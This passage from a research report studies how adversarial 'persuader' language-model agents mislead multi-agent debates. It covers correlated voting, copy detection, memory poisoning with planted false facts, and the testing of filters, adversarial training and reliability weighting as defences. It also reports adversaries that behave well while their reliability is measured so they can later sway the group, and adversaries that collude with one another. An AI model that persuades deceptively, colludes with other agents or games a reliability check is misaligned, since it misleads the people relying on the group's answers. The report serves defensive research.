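| Every speaker separately | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 0.12 |
| Each argument once | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Each argument once, with the one for B capped at 1.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.86 |

The last row has a cap because nobody can check the argument and there is an even chance that its sender is a persuader.

Counting the argument once keeps the odds at 9 to 4 however many agents adopt it, whereas counting every speaker lets the first conversion tip the group, at 9 to 16. The cap has to cover the argument as a whole, because a cap on each speaker only slows the persuader down. With a cap of 1.5 each, six speakers' weights would multiply to 11.4, more than the 9 from the two sources for A.

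With the cap, one uncheckable argument can divide the odds of the correct answer by at most 1.5. It can change the group's answer only if the other evidence gives the correct answer a probability below 0.60. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, belief in the correct answer keeps falling for as long as the persuader keeps talking. The limit depends on the group recognising repeated versions of an argument as the same argument, so a persuader that can fabricate separate sources may get round it.

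### How many voices is a group worth?

Between an exact copy and a fully independent source lie agents whose errors partly overlap, such as copies of one model with different instructions. The formula that Batra and colleagues applied to groups of three is one case of a general rule. For n agents the effective number of independent voices is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of n equally correlated errors has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, while the average of m independent errors has variance v / m. The formula is the value of m that makes the two equal.

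Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent voices. Ten are equivalent to 1.56 and a hundred to 1.66. For a correlation r, the equivalent number can't exceed 1/r, or 1.67 here, however many agents are added. An operator who wants more independent voices has to lower the correlation, for instance by using different models or giving the agents different sources.

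The effective number can be used to discount the log-odds. Five agents that agree, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would have a combined ratio of 1,024 if they were independent. If their effective number is 1.47, the combined ratio is 4 to the power of 1.47, or about 7.7, and the probability of their answer falls from 0.999 to 0.88. This discount is approximate because the formula for the effective number describes the variance of an average, not a likelihood ratio.

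The discount has to be calculated separately for each set of agents that share an origin, because a single discount for the whole debate, like the one Elahi and colleagues fitted, would not change which answer wins. In the debate above, the two sources for A count as two voices because their errors are unrelated, while the three speakers for B count as one because they share an origin.

### People double-count too

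The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term persuasion bias for this failure to allow for possible repetition in the information people receive. In their model, the bias makes a person's influence on the group depend on how well connected that person is, as well as on accuracy. In the standard debate protocol, every agent reads every other agent, so all start equally well connected. Each agent that the persuader converts can then repeat the persuader's argument to those that still disagree.

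Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this mistake when they know exactly where their information comes from. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer guesses. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups had the same information, since anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other three from the averages.

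In one task, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with a mean of 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Their mean is 9.88 because computer A's estimate has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so double-counting helped here. Over many tasks, it pulls guesses too far towards the shared source's estimate.

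The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann score each participant from 0 for no double-counting to 1 for ignoring the overlap completely. The median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones, and most participants scored near 0 or 1. Every participant had seen a diagram of the set-up and passed a test on it. Tripling the reward made no difference.

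Simplifying the task did help. With only two computers and two messages, the median score was 0.00, and it rose to 0.25 when the researchers used four messages to convey the same information. Participants who switched between overlapping and separate tasks, and were told to watch for the difference, also double-counted less than those who saw only overlapping messages. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to.

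Language models may behave differently from these human participants, but repeating a conclusion also swayed the models in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which looks like the same mistake. A debate grows more redundant with every round as agents restate one another's points. It may help to show the agents a short list of underlying sources instead of the full exchange, or to have a program count the sources.

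### How can a system tell who copied whom?

The participants in that experiment had a diagram of who relied on whom, but an operator may have only the answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect copying between websites that publish conflicting facts, using only the answers they give.

Their method treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one. In their opening example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Allowing for the copying corrects two of these errors, and also weighting the sources by accuracy corrects the third.

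To turn this into a calculation, let e be the probability that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. The probability that two sources agree on a wrong answer is

- e² / n if they are independent
- c × e + (1 − c) × e² / n if one copies from the other

In a test on bookstores, Dong and colleagues set e to 0.2, n to 100 and c to 0.8. The probability of a shared mistake is then 0.0004 if the two sources are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other, so a single shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only about 12.

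A source that has probably copied still gets some credit, because it may have worked out part of its material independently. The method takes the sources in turn and multiplies each one's vote by (1 − c × p) for every earlier source that gave the same answer, where p is the probability that one of the two copied from the other. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.4, three sources that agree have votes of 1, 0.68 and 0.46, a total of 2.14. If copying is certain, p is 1 and the votes are 1, 0.2 and 0.04, a total of 1.24. In the five-agent debate, that total would give the three speakers for B a weight of 4 to the power of 1.24, or 5.6, and leave A with a probability of 0.62.

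The score of an answer is the sum, over the sources that give it, of

ln(n × accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) × share of a vote

The logarithm is a log likelihood ratio. For an 80% accurate source on a four-option question, the ratio is the 12 found earlier. So this is the additive rule from Bayes' theorem with a discount for copies, and it was published in 2009.

Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are wrong, which in turn requires knowing which sources copied. The method therefore alternates between estimating which answers are right and which sources copied until the results settle. It has to allow for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied source wins the early votes, looks accurate because it agrees with the winning answers, and gains more weight. A track record built on a group's own verdicts could go wrong in the same way. In simulations where 80% of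 the sources were copiers, weighting by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a simple vote.

The bookstore test used author lists for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online sellers. Dong and colleagues checked the lists for 100 of the books against the books' covers.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
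| Both | 87% |

They also added a group of falsifiers, all promoting the same false value, to a simulation with 25 ordinary sources. When the falsifiers copied all their answers from one leader, even 1,000 of them could not get the false value accepted. Six were enough when they copied only half of their other answers. Four were enough when the leader was right about everything else, but the same kind of group needed more than 700 members to get five false values accepted at once.

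So answer patterns alone may fail to expose a few careful liars. But a debate offers better information than a set of bookstore listings, because its transcript records which agent made an argument first.

### When does varied evidence help?

Counting separate origins assumes that evidence from varied sources gives stronger support than the same amount of evidence from a single source. Philosophers call this the variety-of-evidence thesis, and it has exceptions.

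Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare two positive reports from one instrument with one report from each of two independent instruments. A reliable instrument in their model is always right. An unreliable one is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with a fixed probability a whatever the truth. If s is the probability that an instrument is reliable, two instruments give stronger support than one only when

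(1 − a) × (1 − s) < 1/2

In one of their examples, a and s are both 0.2, so the product is 0.64 and the condition fails. Two positive reports raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.80 if they come from one instrument, and to 0.77 if they come from two. A randomiser that rarely gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is good evidence that it works.

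That exception does not apply to a persuader. A persuader supports its target answer every time, so a is close to 1, the left-hand side is close to 0, and a second independent source is always better than hearing the same source again.

Claveau (2013) replaced the randomiser with a systematically biased source, which is closer to a persuader, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Claveau and Grenier extended his model in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* and proved that two positive reports from sources with fully independent reliability always give more support than two from sources that are reliable or biased together. When reliability is only partly independent, there are again exceptions, some of them even for sources that are probably reliable.

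#### A second argument from the same sender

Bovens and Hartmann also found that a second positive report from the same instrument, about a different fact, can lower confidence in the hypothesis. Their model also applies to a persuader that offers several facts in support of B. Suppose the sender has a 50% chance of being a persuader, and each fact would hold 40% of the time if B were true and 10% of the time if A were. An honest sender reports a fact only when it holds, while a persuader always reports it.

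| Evidence for B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One unchecked fact | 1.27 |
| Two unchecked facts from the same sender | 1.15 |
| Two unchecked facts from two independent senders | 1.62 |
| Two facts that someone has verified | 16 |

The second fact from the same sender weakens the case for B. Even if B is true, both facts hold only 16% of the time, so a sender that claims both is more likely to be a persuader than one that claims a single fact. In a case like this, a list of unchecked supporting points should count for less than a single point would, even though it may impress a reader. Verifying the facts removes this problem, because the group no longer has to rely on the sender's honesty.

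A group must also choose between checking a fact it already has and looking for another. Claveau and Grenier show that checking the same fact is sometimes better. In one example, the fact holds 25% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false, and each source has an even chance of being reliable. Positive reports from two sources raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.85 if both concern the same fact, and to 0.79 if each concerns a different one. Checking the same fact can be better only if the fact is more likely to be absent when the hypothesis is false than to be present when it is true (here, 99% against 25%). If an agent reports a document that would be unlikely to exist unless B were true, a second agent may do better to open that document than to search for another.

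Claveau and Grenier call the variety thesis at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that both earlier models treat an unreliable source as giving no relevant information. A persuader that mixes true facts with false ones doesn't fit that description, and a system that discarded everything the persuader said would lose the true facts.

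### A procedure for debates

The procedure below applies these ideas to a debate between language models. Some of its steps exist in published systems, but the full sequence is a proposal.

1. **Record answers before the discussion.** Each agent states its answer and its evidence before it reads anyone else's. Du and colleagues' protocol already collects independent first answers, but only the final answers decide the result. If the record stays open to the end, the persuader loses the power to erase evidence. A convert can change its answer, but what it found earlier still counts.

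2. **Split messages into claims.** A program or a separate model reduces each message to single statements that someone could check, and notes which answer each one supports. Liu and colleagues' debates go part of the way, since agents there report their evidence separately from their reasoning. The persuader loses whatever it gained from length, tone and repetition within a message. The padding that helped persuaders in Zhao and colleagues' tests would leave no claims behind.

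3. **Trace each claim to its origin.** The origin may be a document, a calculation, the output of a tool or an agent's unsupported word. The transcript shows who introduced a claim, and agents can attach a reference to anything they looked up. Agents' own accounts of who influenced them, which the crop-disease system required, can be wrong, so the transcript is a better guide. Dong and colleagues' method does this step for databases, and applying it to debates is part of the proposal. The persuader loses the appearance of a majority once its converts' arguments lead back to a single message.

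4. **Check the claim.** Someone other than the sender opens the document, repeats the calculation or runs the code. Smith and colleagues' reviewers had documents to check against, and persuasion still worked on many of them. The checker should therefore see the claim and its source without the argument built on them. Here the persuader loses its invented facts.

5. **Group claims by origin.** Everything that rests on one document, or on one agent's word, goes into a single group. Dong and colleagues' discount for copied votes is a numerical version of this step, again for databases. The persuader loses the extra weight that converts would bring. Honest agents that cite the same document also count once.

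6. **Cap the weight of each group.** A group that nobody can check has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/q, or a stricter limit such as 1.5. A verified group can have more, depending on how often sources of that kind have been right. This step is a proposal. It takes away most of the advantage of a better argument, and so most of what a persuader gains from training. It applies to honest agents too, because the system can't tell them apart from the persuader.

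7. **Combine the groups.** The system adds the logarithms of the ratios and reports the answer with its probability. Both Dong and colleagues and Elahi and colleagues add log-odds in this way. The persuader loses the benefit of outlasting the others, since another round changes the total only if it brings new evidence.

Somebody also has to set the likelihood ratios. If the agents choose them during the debate, the persuader can argue about the ratios instead of the answer. An operator can avoid this by fixing the ratio for each type of source in advance, using questions with known answers.

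In the buffer-overflow debate, the first step would record two answers for A and one for B. Anyone with the documentation could confirm the main claim for A, about C functions that copy text without checking whether it fits. The case for B was one agent's judgement that B was more encompassing, with no source to check. Agents 1 and 2 added no new evidence when they switched to B, so their switches would not change the total. If the group had the documentation, it would answer A.

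Without the documentation, both sides would rest on unchecked assertions. Agents 1 and 2 run on the same model, so their agreement on A might count for little more than one agent's answer. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the two sides would have equal evidence, equivalent to one agent each.

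## How well have defences worked in tests?

The full procedure for weighing evidence is a proposal, but researchers have tested several simpler defences in actual debates. Some change which models take part, some hide suspicious messages from the honest agents, and others train those agents to keep their answers. Many of the tests used adversaries that only followed instructions, so the defences may not work against a model trained to persuade.

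### Adding a different model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so replacing one copy with a different model should add a more independent answer to the debate. The new model could also mislead the others. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*.

The debates follow the protocol of Du and colleagues. Three agents answer independently, then have four exchanges. The adversary is an ordinary model told to defend a chosen wrong answer confidently. The main test set, MATH-hard, has 262 difficult mathematics problems, and the researchers ran each debate three times.

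Their first measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of honest agents' answer changes that result in a wrong answer. If honest agents change ten answers and seven of the new answers are wrong, the rate is 70%. A change from one wrong answer to another counts as harmful. The researchers measured the rate at the first exchange, when every agent has just seen the others' independent answers.

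The table shows results for honest Llama-3.1-70B agents debating with different partners as the third agent. The last column gives the honest agents' accuracy at the end of the debate.

| Third agent | Answers that changed | Harmful-revision rate | Harmful changes, as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| Honest gpt-oss-120b | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71.1% |
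| Adversarial gpt-oss-120b | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

With an honest partner from another family, the Llama agents changed their answers more than three times as often, and most of the extra changes were corrections. With an adversarial partner, they changed their answers about as often, but nearly always for the worse.

The harmful-revision rate alone understates the adversary's effect. It barely differs between the all-Llama panel and the panel with the adversary, although the adversary more than tripled the number of harmful changes and halved the final accuracy. Agents in the all-Llama panel rarely changed their answers, but when they did, the new answer was usually wrong, so the rate was close to its maximum even without the adversary.

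This affects the advice that Nilayam and colleagues draw from it. Suppose an operator is considering a new model that might be adversarial. On average, adding it helps if the probability that it is adversarial is below

gain from an honest newcomer / (gain from an honest newcomer + loss from an adversarial one)

For the Llama panel, an honest newcomer lowers the harmful-revision rate by 53.9 points and an adversarial one raises it by 0.9. By this measure, adding a newcomer helps on average unless the probability that it is adversarial exceeds 98.4%, which would justify adding a model that is almost certainly hostile. Final accuracy gives a more believable threshold of 59%, since an honest newcomer adds 29.3 points and an adversarial one removes 20.0.

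| Honest agents and questions | Threshold from harmful-revision rate | Threshold from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, grade-school mathematics | 77% | 34% |

The GPT-4.1 threshold is high because the adversary hardly hurt that panel. With three copies of GPT-4.1, the harmful-revision rate was 73.6% and final accuracy was 74.8%. The figures were 58.8% and 81.4% with an honest gpt-oss-120b, and 75.7% and 74.5% with an adversarial one. For the small Llama agents, whose partner was the equally small Gemma 2B, an adversarial newcomer lowered accuracy about twice as much as an honest one raised it.

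#### When an adversary is already present

Nilayam and colleagues tested whether bringing in a new honest agent helps when an operator suspects that one of the current agents is hostile but does not know which. They started with two honest copies of a model and one adversarial copy, then replaced one honest copy with an honest gpt-oss-120b.

Here they also used the flip rate. Among the questions that all honest agents answer correctly at first, it is the share that at least one of them gets wrong by the end.

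| Honest agents and questions | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary and honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench (university-level science) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The newcomer lowered both the flip rate and the harmful-revision rate in all three settings. The harmful-revision rate fell from 87.2% to 43.7% for Llama, from 72.5% to 55.9% for GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard, and from 64.4% to 56.4% on SciBench.

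Part of this improvement comes from a change in which agents count as honest. The flip rate covers two copies of the same model before the swap, and one copy plus gpt-oss-120b afterwards. If gpt-oss-120b never abandoned a correct answer but did nothing to protect its partner, the rate would still fall because only one agent could flip. Assuming the two original copies flip independently, it would fall from 30.8% to 16.8% for Llama, from 9.1% to 4.7% for GPT-4.1 on MATH-hard, and from 7.3% to 3.7% on SciBench.

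The Llama result is well below that figure, so the remaining Llama agent probably became more resistant. The SciBench result is slightly below it. On MATH-hard, the change in which agents are counted could explain all of GPT-4.1's improvement. Copies of one model often change their answers together, which would make this effect smaller, but measuring how much protection the remaining copy received would require separate figures for it.

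#### Is it diversity or ability?

The newcomer, gpt-oss-120b, comes from a different model family than the Llama agents and is probably much better at mathematics. After a single exchange with it, the accuracy of the honest Llama agents rose from 43.8% to 69.8%, which suggests that it often had a correct solution that they lacked. GPT-4.1 was already right on 76% of the problems and gained less than 5 points from the same exchange. If ability were the main cause of the benefit, one would expect the benefit to shrink like this as the original agents get stronger.

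Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding either a newcomer from another family that is no more accurate than the original agents, or a stronger model from the same family. Nilayam and colleagues did neither. They did test an attacker of equal ability, an adversarial copy of the honest agents' own model, and it still harmed the Llama panel. So an adversary doesn't need to be more capable than its targets, but this result doesn't explain why an honest newcomer helps.

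Nilayam and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 against four versions of the adversary's message, ranging from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation. In order of increasing sophistication, the flip rates were 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0%, which show no clear trend with 100 problems per version. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that training a persuader greatly increases the damage, because the false derivations contained errors that a capable model could check, and Nilayam and colleagues don't extend their result to more deceptive arguments. Ju and colleagues have a trained persuader but leave mixed panels for future work.

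### Filters from fault-tolerant computing

Distributed computing has long had methods for reaching agreement when some participants are faulty. Ju and colleagues adapted three of these methods to debate. Each one filters out some of the replies an honest agent would otherwise read before revising its answer.

**W-MSR** (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced) comes from systems that exchange numbers, such as networks of sensors. Each participant discards the most extreme values it receives. If an agent receives 3, 4 and 20 and allows for one faulty participant, it drops 3 and 20 and keeps 4. Multiple-choice answers have no highest or lowest value, so in the debate version each honest agent drops the disagreeing reply whose answer has the fewest supporters.

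**CP-WBFT** (confidence probing-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance) comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025). The original method measures an agent's confidence either by asking the agent or by reading its model's internal states. Less confident agents first revise their answers based on those of more confident agents, and the system then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In the debate version, each honest agent hides every reply whose confidence is below its own, and a majority vote decides the result.

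**SAC** (self-anchored consensus) comes from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). Each agent uses its own model to score the content of every reply, including its own, and may discard replies that score lower than its own. The scores deliberately exclude the senders' stated confidence. In the debate version, a separate copy of a model does the scoring, and each honest agent drops at most one reply.

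The table gives the honest agents' final accuracy on the MMLU-Pro questions. It also includes adversarial training, which changes the agents instead of what they read.

| Defence | No persuader | Trained persuader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

None of the filters reduced accuracy much in honest debates. Under attack, W-MSR recovered almost half of the lost accuracy, SAC about a quarter and CP-WBFT about a sixth. Even with the best filter, the honest agents gave more wrong answers than right ones.

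#### Why the filters let the persuader through

W-MSR works best at the start, when the persuader is likely to be alone in supporting its target answer. Once one honest agent switches, two agents support that answer, but the filter removes only one reply, so the remaining honest agents still read at least one argument for it. The honest agents were also wrong on about 31% of questions without an attack, so some debates would have begun with a split that made the persuader harder to single out.

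The confidence filter, CP-WBFT, had an advantage in this test. A program inserted the target answer into the persuader's reply, and the persuader's model often gave that answer a low probability, which is what the filter is designed to detect. A persuader whose model wrote the answer might get a higher confidence score. Despite this advantage, CP-WBFT recovered only 7 percentage points. An honest agent that is even less confident than the persuader still sees the persuader's reply, and such an agent is probably one of the easiest to convince. An agent that has switched to the target answer and become confident would also pass the filter.

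SAC scores the message itself instead of using the sender's confidence, so it depends on a model detecting bad arguments. The honest agents fail at this same task. If the scoring model mistakes a false derivation for a sound one, the persuader's reply can score higher than an honest agent's own.

The effect of W-MSR is clearer in the consensus game, in which agents try to gather at one position on a line. Against a participant that moved at random, W-MSR raised the share of games ending in consensus from 30.4% to 66.1%. Against the trained persuader, it raised the share only from 14.0% to 23.3%. Like the median, the filter stops erratic values but not persuasion.

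The other two filters, CP-WBFT and SAC, made no difference against the trained persuader in that game, where consensus stayed just under 14%. With no attack, CP-WBFT raised consensus from 45.8% to 71.5%, while SAC lowered it to 25.1%. An operator should therefore also test a filter on honest groups, because it can remove messages that the agents need to coordinate.

These results apply to the adapted versions. A different adaptation might do better, especially for CP-WBFT, because the debate test replaced its final step with a majority vote.

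### Training honest agents to resist

Adversarial training was by far the most successful defence Ju and colleagues tried. It teaches an honest agent to prefer the answer it would have given without the persuader.

1. The researchers run the persuader against the honest agents and save what each agent had read before it replied.
2. They look up the answer that the same agent gave to the same question, in the same round, of a debate without the persuader.
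3. The honest agents' model writes four new replies to the saved material, and up to eight more if none of the first four matches that earlier answer.
4. The researchers pair a reply that matches with one that doesn't, then train the model to make the matching reply more probable than the other.

They trained the model on 5,652 such pairs. The method needs no answer key, because it rewards consistency rather than correctness. An agent that would have been wrong without the persuader therefore learns to keep its wrong answer. Accuracy in ordinary debates rose slightly after training, from 68.9% to 71.3%.

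Under attack, the trained agents scored 68.8%, about the same as untrained agents without an attack. They had trained on arguments from an earlier version of the persuader, so they had not simply memorised the final version's messages. They also resisted P-RL, the strongest of the earlier persuaders, which researchers had trained separately and by a different method. Their accuracy against it was 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

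However, Ju and colleagues trained their persuader on transcripts from an undefended group and did not retrain it against any of the defences. A real attacker with transcripts from the defended group could train on those instead. The figure of 68.8% shows that agents can learn to resist existing persuaders, but not how long their resistance would last if the attacker could respond.

The training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro. The persuader's skill carried over to medicine and graduate-level science, but whether the defence does too is untested. The defence also requires fine-tuning the honest agents, which may rule out models available only through a provider's service.

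### Changing how the group debates

Some defences need no training or filter. In *When Allies Turn Foes*, Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested groups of one to five honest agents with one or two adversaries on four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B. The questions covered general and medical knowledge, reasoning about long texts, and social bias.

They measured resistance with a score from 0 to 1, the System Defense Index. It considers only honest agents whose first answer differs from the adversary's. For a debate of T rounds, the score is

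(average round in which agents first adopt the adversary's answer / (T + 1)) × (share of their answers that differ from the adversary's)

If no honest agent adopts the adversary's answer, the first term is 1. In a three-round debate with one honest agent that switches in the last round, the score is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5. If the agent switches in the second round and doesn't switch back, the score is 2/4 × 1/3 = 0.17. The score is therefore higher when agents switch later, as well as when they never switch. It doesn't measure accuracy, since an agent that moves to a different wrong answer still counts as having resisted.

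By this measure, four changes helped:

- **More honest agents.** Larger groups generally resisted better on all four models, although the score didn't rise with every added agent.
- **Simultaneous replies.** Groups resisted best when everyone replied at once, using only the previous round's messages. They did worst when agents spoke in turn from the beginning. Giving independent first answers and then taking turns came in between.
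- **Self-reflection.** GPT-3.5 agents resisted better on average when they had to re-examine their earlier answers.
- **Agreement before exposure.** The adversary stayed out of the debate for up to three rounds while the honest agents reached a consensus. They were then harder to move.

The result for simultaneous replies fits the engineering study, in which a misleading adviser had more influence when it spoke first. It also supports the standard debate protocol, in which agents already reply simultaneously. The fourth change, keeping one agent out for three rounds, is hard to use directly because an operator who knew which agent to keep out would remove it altogether.

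Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 mini groups were worse at resisting adversaries on long texts and bias than on general and medical knowledge. A group that works from supplied documents may therefore need more protection than one that answers from memory. The adversaries in these tests followed instructions and had no training in persuasion, so it is unclear whether any of the four changes, or the warning that Amayuelas and colleagues tested, would stop a trained persuader.

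### Tests closest to evidence weighting

No published study appears to have tested grouping evidence by source as a defence against a trained persuader. Several studies have tested parts of this defence, usually under easier conditions.

#### Quotations that a judge can trust

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave an early reason for optimism. Two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a text, and a judge who couldn't read the text chose between them. The debaters could quote from the text, and the system marked which quotations actually appeared in it. In this test, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

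Two differences between this experiment and the persuader tests may explain why their results seem to conflict. Each debater arguing for a wrong answer faced a similarly skilled opponent assigned to defend the correct one, whereas honest agents in a standard debate may abandon the correct answer. The judge also saw quotations that neither debater could invent. These could still be misleading or out of context, and the judge decided how much weight to give them, so the experiment doesn't test a rule for weighing evidence. It does show that skill in argument can favour the truth when both sides have an advocate and the judge can trust that the quotations are genuine.

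#### Showing agents where conflicting claims come from

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about sources protects a debate from false facts. Three agents debated for two rounds, using facts from a shared memory, and a judge gave the final answer. The agents and the judge all ran on gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers planted false facts in the memory. For example, if the memory recorded where someone worked, the planted fact could name a different employer. Each planted fact had a date 30 days after the true fact's date and the name of a writer who took no part in the debate. A system that always trusted the latest entry would pick the false one.

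In one version of the system, the memory passed on only the claim it ranked highest. In the other, the agents saw all the conflicting claims, each with its author, a trust score, the amount of supporting evidence and whether a later entry had replaced it. Showing all the claims reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122. It also raised the average F1 score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one, from 0.116 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1.

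Accuracy improved by more than the drop in successful attacks can explain. An increase of 0.34 over 122 questions equals about 41 more fully correct answers, but only 15 fewer attacks succeeded. Much of the benefit must have come from giving the agents useful facts that the other version had left out. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of seeing the conflicting claims from that of seeing their sources, because the agents received both.

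The size of the effect depended on how many facts the memory search could return. The limit was originally 40, so most of the planted facts never reached the stage at which the two versions differed. With that limit, showing the conflict raised F1 by only 0.084 on the questions with planted facts, and successful attacks fell from 5 to 3 out of 51, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers raised the limit to 200 after discovering the problem. They report both sets of results, but the larger effect comes from a setting they hadn't chosen in advance.

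An automatic trust filter did worse than the agents. It scored each new fact by how well it fitted what the memory already held, and even after repairs it rejected only 3 of the 122 planted facts. All of the false answers were names already in the memory, compared with only 53% of the correct answers, so false facts built from familiar names looked more plausible to the filter than true facts that introduced new ones. With the higher search limit, the filter lowered F1 by 0.075, mainly because it marked true facts as out of date. Giving source information to the component that chose how to search the memory also lowered F1, by 0.096.

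These results support checking a claim against its source instead of judging how plausible it sounds. They don't show that the debate would withstand an agent trying to persuade the others, because the planted facts came without arguments and no agent in the debate defended them.

#### Giving less weight to similar reasoning

A system could also estimate how independent agents are from the text of their reasoning. In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees*, Patel (2026) had three copies of Qwen2.5-14B solve 100 grade-school mathematics problems in different roles. Patel converted each agent's reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Their average similarity was 0.888, out of a maximum of 1. By a related measure, the three agents produced the equivalent of about 2.17 distinct lines of reasoning.

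Patel then used these comparisons to set the agents' weights. The resulting method was right on 87% of the problems, compared with 84% for a vote among independent answers, and used 26% fewer tokens. But the method also lets agents share hints, which contributed more than the weights did. Results varied by 1 to 3 points when he repeated the same method, so the three-point gain on 100 problems is weak evidence.

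The test had no adversary, and similar wording is an unreliable sign of a shared source. Two agents that solve a problem correctly may well write similar solutions, and an agent that has been persuaded can repeat the persuader's argument in new words. A rule that rewards unusual reasoning might give extra weight to a lone persuader.

#### Counting first answers and reversing bad advice

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) has the strongest results against live adversaries. Its method records only which agent proposed, challenged or accepted each answer, and ignores the text of the debate. It then weights each move by how reliable the agent was on questions with known answers, of which about 25 are enough.

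On a question with two options, A and B, an agent's weight is the log-odds of its reliability. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One that is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39, so its support for B counts as evidence for A. If two such agents choose B and the 60% agent chooses A, then A loses the vote. But if the agents' errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 × 4 × 4 = 24 to 1.

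The researchers tested panels of three different models with one or two adversaries instructed to argue for wrong answers and support each other. The table shows accuracy with one adversary and then with two.

| Method | Two-option claims | PubMedQA (three options) | MMLU (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57% / 37% | 44% / 21% | 67% / 43% |
| One reliability per agent | 79% / 73% | 61% / 47% | 73% / 70% |
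| Each agent's pattern of errors | 81% / 89% | 74% / 84% | 75% / 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% / 87% | 72% / 75% | 81% / 74% |

The third method records which answers an agent tends to support when each option is correct. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, learns weights from the same records and did better on MMLU. The advantage therefore comes from learning which agents are reliable rather than from one particular formula.

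Reading the arguments was much less effective. In the Mixture-of-Agents method, another model reads the agents' responses and writes a final answer. On the two-option claims, that model was right 56% of the time with one adversary and 48% with two, even though it was stronger than any of the three debaters.

On the two-option claims, recording each agent's errors gave higher accuracy with two adversaries (89%) than with none (76%), because the adversaries were wrong so consistently that the method could learn the right answer by reversing theirs. Like any method based on track records, it can't detect a persuader that is usually honest. Stan and Napoletano found that an adversary could keep its influence by behaving well while the system measured its reliability, and that moving the adversaries to different seats from question to question could defeat the method.

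This method weights agents rather than sources, but one test is directly relevant to the proposal to record answers before discussion. The researchers applied the version with one reliability per agent to only the first answers in each debate. With two adversaries, accuracy on the two-option claims rose from 74% to 93%. The adversaries still voted, and the method still reversed their votes, but their arguments could no longer change the honest agent's answer before the system counted it.

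## Where can evidence weighting fail, and what does it cost?

Recording agents' first answers stops a persuader from changing them before the system counts them, but honest agents can share a mistake before any persuasion begins. If different models tend to pick the same wrong answer, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate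 models, even when they had different makers and architectures.

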